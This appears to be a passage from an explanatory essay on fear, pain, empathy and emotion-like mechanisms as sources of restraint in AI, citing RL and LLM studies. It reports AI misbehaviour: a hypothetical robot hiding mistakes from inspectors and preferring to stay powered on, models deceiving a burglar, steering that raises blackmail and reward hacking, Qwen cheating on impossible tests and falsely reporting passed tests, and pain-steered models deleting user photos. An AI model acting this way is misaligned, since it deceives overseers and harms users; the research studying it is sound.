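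Man and Damasio described the idea but did not test it. A robot built this way would respond to consequences for itself, but it would avoid harming people only when harming them also harmed the robot. If it avoided bumping into warehouse staff because collisions damaged its arm, padding the arm would remove that reason. It would also have a reason to stay switched on, since a robot without power is far from its ideal state. Designers could leave shutdown out of D, but the robot might still hide its mistakes from an inspector if it had learned that failed inspections lead to days without charging.

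### A learned danger signal

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an artificial learner can forget a disaster it has learned to avoid. The paper studies deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and keep training it on a store of recent experience. Once the learner avoids the disaster, no new examples of it enter the store and the old ones eventually drop out. The estimates then drift until the learner makes the same mistake again. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the examples that carried it are gone. Lipton and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

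Their remedy is a second network that estimates F, the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It keeps the dangerous ones permanently and trains the second network on equal numbers of each. The first network then learns from a reduced value:

target value = reward + best value available next − λF

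The fear factor, λ, sets how heavily the learner weighs danger. Suppose a step towards a cliff edge earns 1 point and leads to a spot worth another 10, while a step back earns nothing and leads to a spot worth 9. Without fear, the learner prefers the step forward, because it is worth 11 points and the step back is worth 9. If F is 0.2 at the edge and λ is 40, a penalty of 8 reduces the value of the step forward to 3.

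Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on a game in which a player gets more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary learner soon played well, but then drifted into always walking uphill and kept falling. The learners with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second game, balancing a pole on a cart, the fear signal worked poorly when it covered only the last five steps before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole.

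Results on three Atari games were more mixed. Intrinsic fear raised scores in all three, and in Asteroids it also reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the learner lost lives about as often as without intrinsic fear. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points, in which case the reward outweighed the fear.

They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous situations, an accurate fear signal lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.01 per step. For a robot that assists surgeons and has to work near danger 30 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 0.15, so the guarantee is much weaker for machines that do risky work.

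Later designs are meant to stop rewards from outweighing danger. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a self-driving system that keeps its predicted fear below a set limit, using the same kind of adjustable multiplier as constrained reinforcement learning. The system also ends a journey at any safety violation and applies a penalty large enough that every unsafe journey scores worse than every safe one. If a journey had 100 steps and each could earn at most 1 point, a penalty above 100 would be enough. Setting the penalty requires a known limit on how much a journey can earn, and applying it requires the system to detect the violation.

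Too much fear also causes problems. Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, built a fear signal modelled on the early development of the amygdala. The signal kept their agent away from fatal situations that otherwise gave no warning. When they changed the threshold at which it switched on, the agent's behaviour resembled an anxiety disorder.

Intrinsic fear can cover any event that a designer labels as a catastrophe, including harm to others. If the label is "hit a pedestrian", F estimates the chance of hitting one, which doesn't fall just because there are no witnesses. This label could therefore produce restraint even where a penalty is unlikely, whereas with the label "received a fine", F would fall when nobody is watching. Someone still has to recognise and label each kind of harm, because the learner otherwise has no reason to fear it.

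### Separate memories for reward and punishment

Most artificial learners add rewards and punishments into one total, so a large enough gain cancels any loss. In 2017, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that keeps them separate. One learner estimates the most reward each action could lead to, another estimates the most pain, and the system weighs both estimates when it chooses. On a narrow path beside a drop, the first estimate is based on staying on the path and the second on falling. In simulated tests, this made early exploration considerably safer.

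Seymour and other colleagues later measured what such caution costs. The model that Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* combines an ordinary learner with a Pavlovian fear system, which learns how much pain to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw from it. A weight, ω, divides control between them. In a choice between approaching and withdrawing, the scores are roughly:

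approach = (1 − ω) × learned value of approaching

withdraw = (1 − ω) × learned value of withdrawing + ω × expected pain

Suppose approaching has a learned value of 1, withdrawing has a learned value of 0.2 and the expected pain is 0.8.

| ω | Score for approaching | Score for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

In simulations by Mahajan and colleagues, agents made 1,000 trips across a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Agents with ω set to 0.5 suffered less pain than agents without fear but took more steps. At 0.9, they avoided pain so strongly that they lost track of the goal, wandered for longer and suffered more pain. The best compromise was an ω that rose and fell with how surprising recent outcomes had been. It made the agent cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and less cautious once it had learned them. This agent was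 nearly as safe as one with ω fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

In another maze, a reward of 1 lay beyond painful squares that took away at least 0.5, and a reward of 0.1 could be reached without pain. Agents without fear chose each about equally often, while fearful ones increasingly chose the small reward and barely learned what the other was worth. Mahajan and colleagues regard this as an advantage when damage could be fatal, because no later gain makes up for death. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) found less of a conflict between safety and speed. Its simulated navigator learned faster with Pavlovian learning added and kept a safer distance from areas without a GPS signal.

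Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people adjust their fear in the same way by asking 28 volunteers to touch virtual jellyfish or pull away from them, with a painful shock for many of the wrong choices. Direct measures of the volunteers' choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, but a model with flexible fear fitted the data better than one with constant fear. The outcomes only became more predictable during the session, so the experiment didn't test whether fear would rise again if they became less predictable.

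The researchers note that an ordinary learner that was more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, and they do not argue that a fear system is necessary. All these agents were avoiding pain to themselves, and the simulations contained nobody else they could hurt.

### Giving weight to someone else's outcomes

In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues including Damasio argued that most work on artificial empathy had copied the wrong part of empathy, producing systems that recognise distress and respond in a sympathetic tone but have cognitive empathy at best. They proposed first giving machines a vulnerable internal state, as Man and Damasio had suggested, and then having them model other people's states in the same terms, so that they would treat harm to others as something to avoid.

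This proposal was also untested. The human evidence gives some reason to doubt that concern for others has to start with self-protection, since S.M., the woman without an amygdala, seems to care about other people although she feels almost no fear. However, a machine might lack the other emotions she can rely on.

A simpler approach is to include the other party's outcomes directly in the calculation. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did this with agents that choose whichever action has the lowest expected cost, G:

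G = (1 − λ) × G for self + λ × G for other

In this formula, λ is the degree of concern, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only its partner. A separate part of the program predicts what the partner will do, so the researchers could vary prediction and concern independently.

The agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round against a partner who is sure to cooperate, a selfish agent defects, because defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. At λ = 0.5, defecting is worth 2.5 (half of 5 plus half of nothing) and cooperating is still worth 3. Cooperation becomes the better choice once λ passes 0.4.

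Albarracin and colleagues found that better prediction did not make up for a lack of concern. Agents with no concern for their partners (λ = 0) mostly defected even when they learned to predict them, while two agents with enough concern for each other kept cooperating. This makes precise the idea that a person can read others well without caring about them.

In the simulations, selfish partners also exploited caring ones. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.5 faces a partner who always defects. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and its partner gets 5, an outcome the agent values at 2.5. If it defects, each gets 1, which it values at 1. The agent therefore keeps cooperating and gets nothing.

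Of the mechanisms so far, this one addresses concern for others most directly, and it applies whether or not anyone could punish the agent. It doesn't require feeling, because λ is only a number. But a large enough gain to the agent can still outweigh a smaller loss to someone else. The program in the game also has the exact value of each outcome to the partner, while a system outside the game would have to estimate people's welfare and might learn to raise the estimate without helping anyone.

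### Overlap between self and other

Another method changes a language model's internal activity instead of its goals. It is based on the idea that people empathise partly by using the same brain activity for their own experiences and other people's. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found more of this overlap in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

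They gave a model pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The training loss is the average squared difference between the activity the two sentences produce at one layer, so training makes the model process the sentence about Bob more like the one about itself.

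In the test, the model and Bob compete for the more expensive of two items, and Bob asks which room it is in. Directing him to the room with the cheaper item counts as deception. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

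The models' general ability changed little, and they could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. The training carried over to new stories better in some models than in others. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving altogether, while Mistral still deceived 99.7 per cent of the time.

The result is weaker evidence of concern for others than the comparison with empathy suggests. A model that wants the expensive item should name the room where it is when asked to suggest a room to itself. Training the model to treat Bob's question the same way therefore comes close to teaching it the honest answer. The honest answer also helps a burglar, so someone who cared about the owner might well lie.

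A second experiment is more relevant to restraint. Carauleanu and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a setting that rewarded it for luring another agent into a trap. Overlap training made it behave much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward remained. Both experiments used simple settings, and the researchers had not yet tested the method on a model deliberately hiding its aims.

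### The wish for approval

Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, has looked for the instinct that keeps most people from being ruthless. His main candidate is Approval Reward, a reward he believes the brain produces when a person thinks about someone else approving of them. In his account, it leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire.

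Approval Reward can affect people's behavior even when the person whose approval they want is absent. Someone alone in an unattended shop may pay because they imagine what their grandmother would say, and Byrnes points out that people sometimes keep to a principle even when everyone around them will scorn them for it. Approval Reward is therefore the proposal here that most directly addresses restraint when no penalty is likely. Its effect depends on whose approval a person wants, since a teenager who wants a gang's respect will follow the gang's norms.

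One difficulty Byrnes acknowledges is that an AI system that learns from scratch stores its concepts as unlabeled patterns, so a designer would need some way to find the pattern that means "she thinks well of me" and attach a reward to it. He also warns that a crude version could go badly wrong, because an AI whose overriding goal was to please people with its answers would try to convince them whether or not the answers were right. In 2026, he wrote that he expected an AI's motives to develop messily, with a result that was hard to predict. He was still looking for a plan that could plausibly work, and hoped to make it easier to test later.

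### Emotion representations in language models

Language models may already have something that serves some of the functions of affect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The resulting pattern is called an emotion vector.

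The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its wording. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user claimed to have taken 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user claimed 1,000, though only one digit differed. Researchers can also add a vector to the model's activity as it runs, which is called steering. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read descriptions of some activities made it prefer them more, and adding the "hostile" vector made it prefer them less. Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports them in much smaller models, some with only 124 million parameters, and *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports them across languages.

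*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering a model with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent, and the rate of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent. So an affect-like mechanism can also make a system more likely to cause harm, as desperation does in people.

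Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied a related pattern that they call task badness. They derived it from stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly, and none of the stories included cheating. They then gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which nobody could pass honestly. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell sharply afterwards.

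On one of these tasks, Qwen cheated 97 per cent of the time without steering. The table gives the results when the researchers subtracted task badness at increasing strengths. The last column covers only the runs without cheating.

| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

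At the mildest of these strengths, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. At the strongest, it stopped cheating largely because it no longer detected its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after receiving a result that showed it had failed. Removing the distress completely would therefore produce a model that seemed honest but was mistaken about its results.

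Subtracting task badness also reduced cheating in two other models, though it made no difference to one of them, Gemma 4, on a second task, whose instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden. The steering in Qwen was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a cheat, so it probably exaggerates how much the pattern matters in ordinary use. But natural changes can matter too. When Jhaveri and colleagues kept rejecting an earlier Gemma model's answers, without steering it, the model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it looked at an answer key against the rules rose by 38 percentage points.

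In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) doubts that these patterns are about emotion. People describe difficult situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation may only represent that the model has few options left. Peiris cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. If negative emotion in general led to misconduct, one would expect the reverse. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, had much the same effect as one for paranoia. Perhaps both made the model treat the situation as one that required care.

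The results from Qwen count somewhat against this view. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into a part that resembled emotion vectors and a remainder. Subtracting the emotion-like part lowered cheating to 33 per cent, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70 per cent. This doesn't settle the question, because the stories used to derive the emotion vectors also describe situations. Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors in cases where a model calmly hid what it had done. If their activation didn't rise, developers who monitored for desperation would miss that kind of misconduct.

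Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, report that some emotions made models safer, but that strengthening an emotion did not always increase its effect. The effect on safety therefore depends on which emotion a designer strengthens and by how much.

### Pain without a lesson

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in *The Pain Axis* that adding pain to models made them less careful, contrary to what might be expected if pain restrains people. They identified an internal pattern for pain in 25 models that differed from the patterns for fear and sadness. It responded when a user mistreated the model, but not when the user described their own suffering. They then added the pattern to Qwen 2.5 models that had to choose between buttons. The models pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's parameters or their own in 51 to 94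 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without the added pattern. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. Adding the fear pattern at the same strength had far less effect.

The researchers applied the pain vector whatever the model was doing, so it carried no information about which button was harmful. This makes it a poor imitation of how pain deters people. The experiment does not show whether a signal that appeared only when a model considered a harmful act would restrain the model. Paul Brand's patients could switch off a warning of that kind, and a capable system might learn to do the same.

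Any design that works by hurting the AI also raises the question of whether it is wrong to build it. Tagliabue and colleagues note that people usually treat an animal's capacity for pain as enough reason to protect it. Nobody knows whether a machine could feel pain, but Man and Damasio aimed for a machine with something like feelings, so the better their proposal worked, the more serious the problem would be. A danger estimate such as F seems to avoid this problem because it is only a prediction.

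In a language model, however, a penalty may be more than a number, because training can draw on a pattern that already represents how well things are going for the model. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used rewards to train a model to navigate a maze described in neutral terms. The training drew on such a pattern, and strengthening or weakening it changed the model's tone, its confidence and how often it refused harmless requests.

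Jhaveri and colleagues call such states "functional welfare" and argue that developers should monitor them for safety reasons, whether or not the models experience anything. Safety and welfare do not always conflict. For example, when they trained Gemma on its own accounts of solving problems, it showed less frustration at rejection and broke the rules less often.
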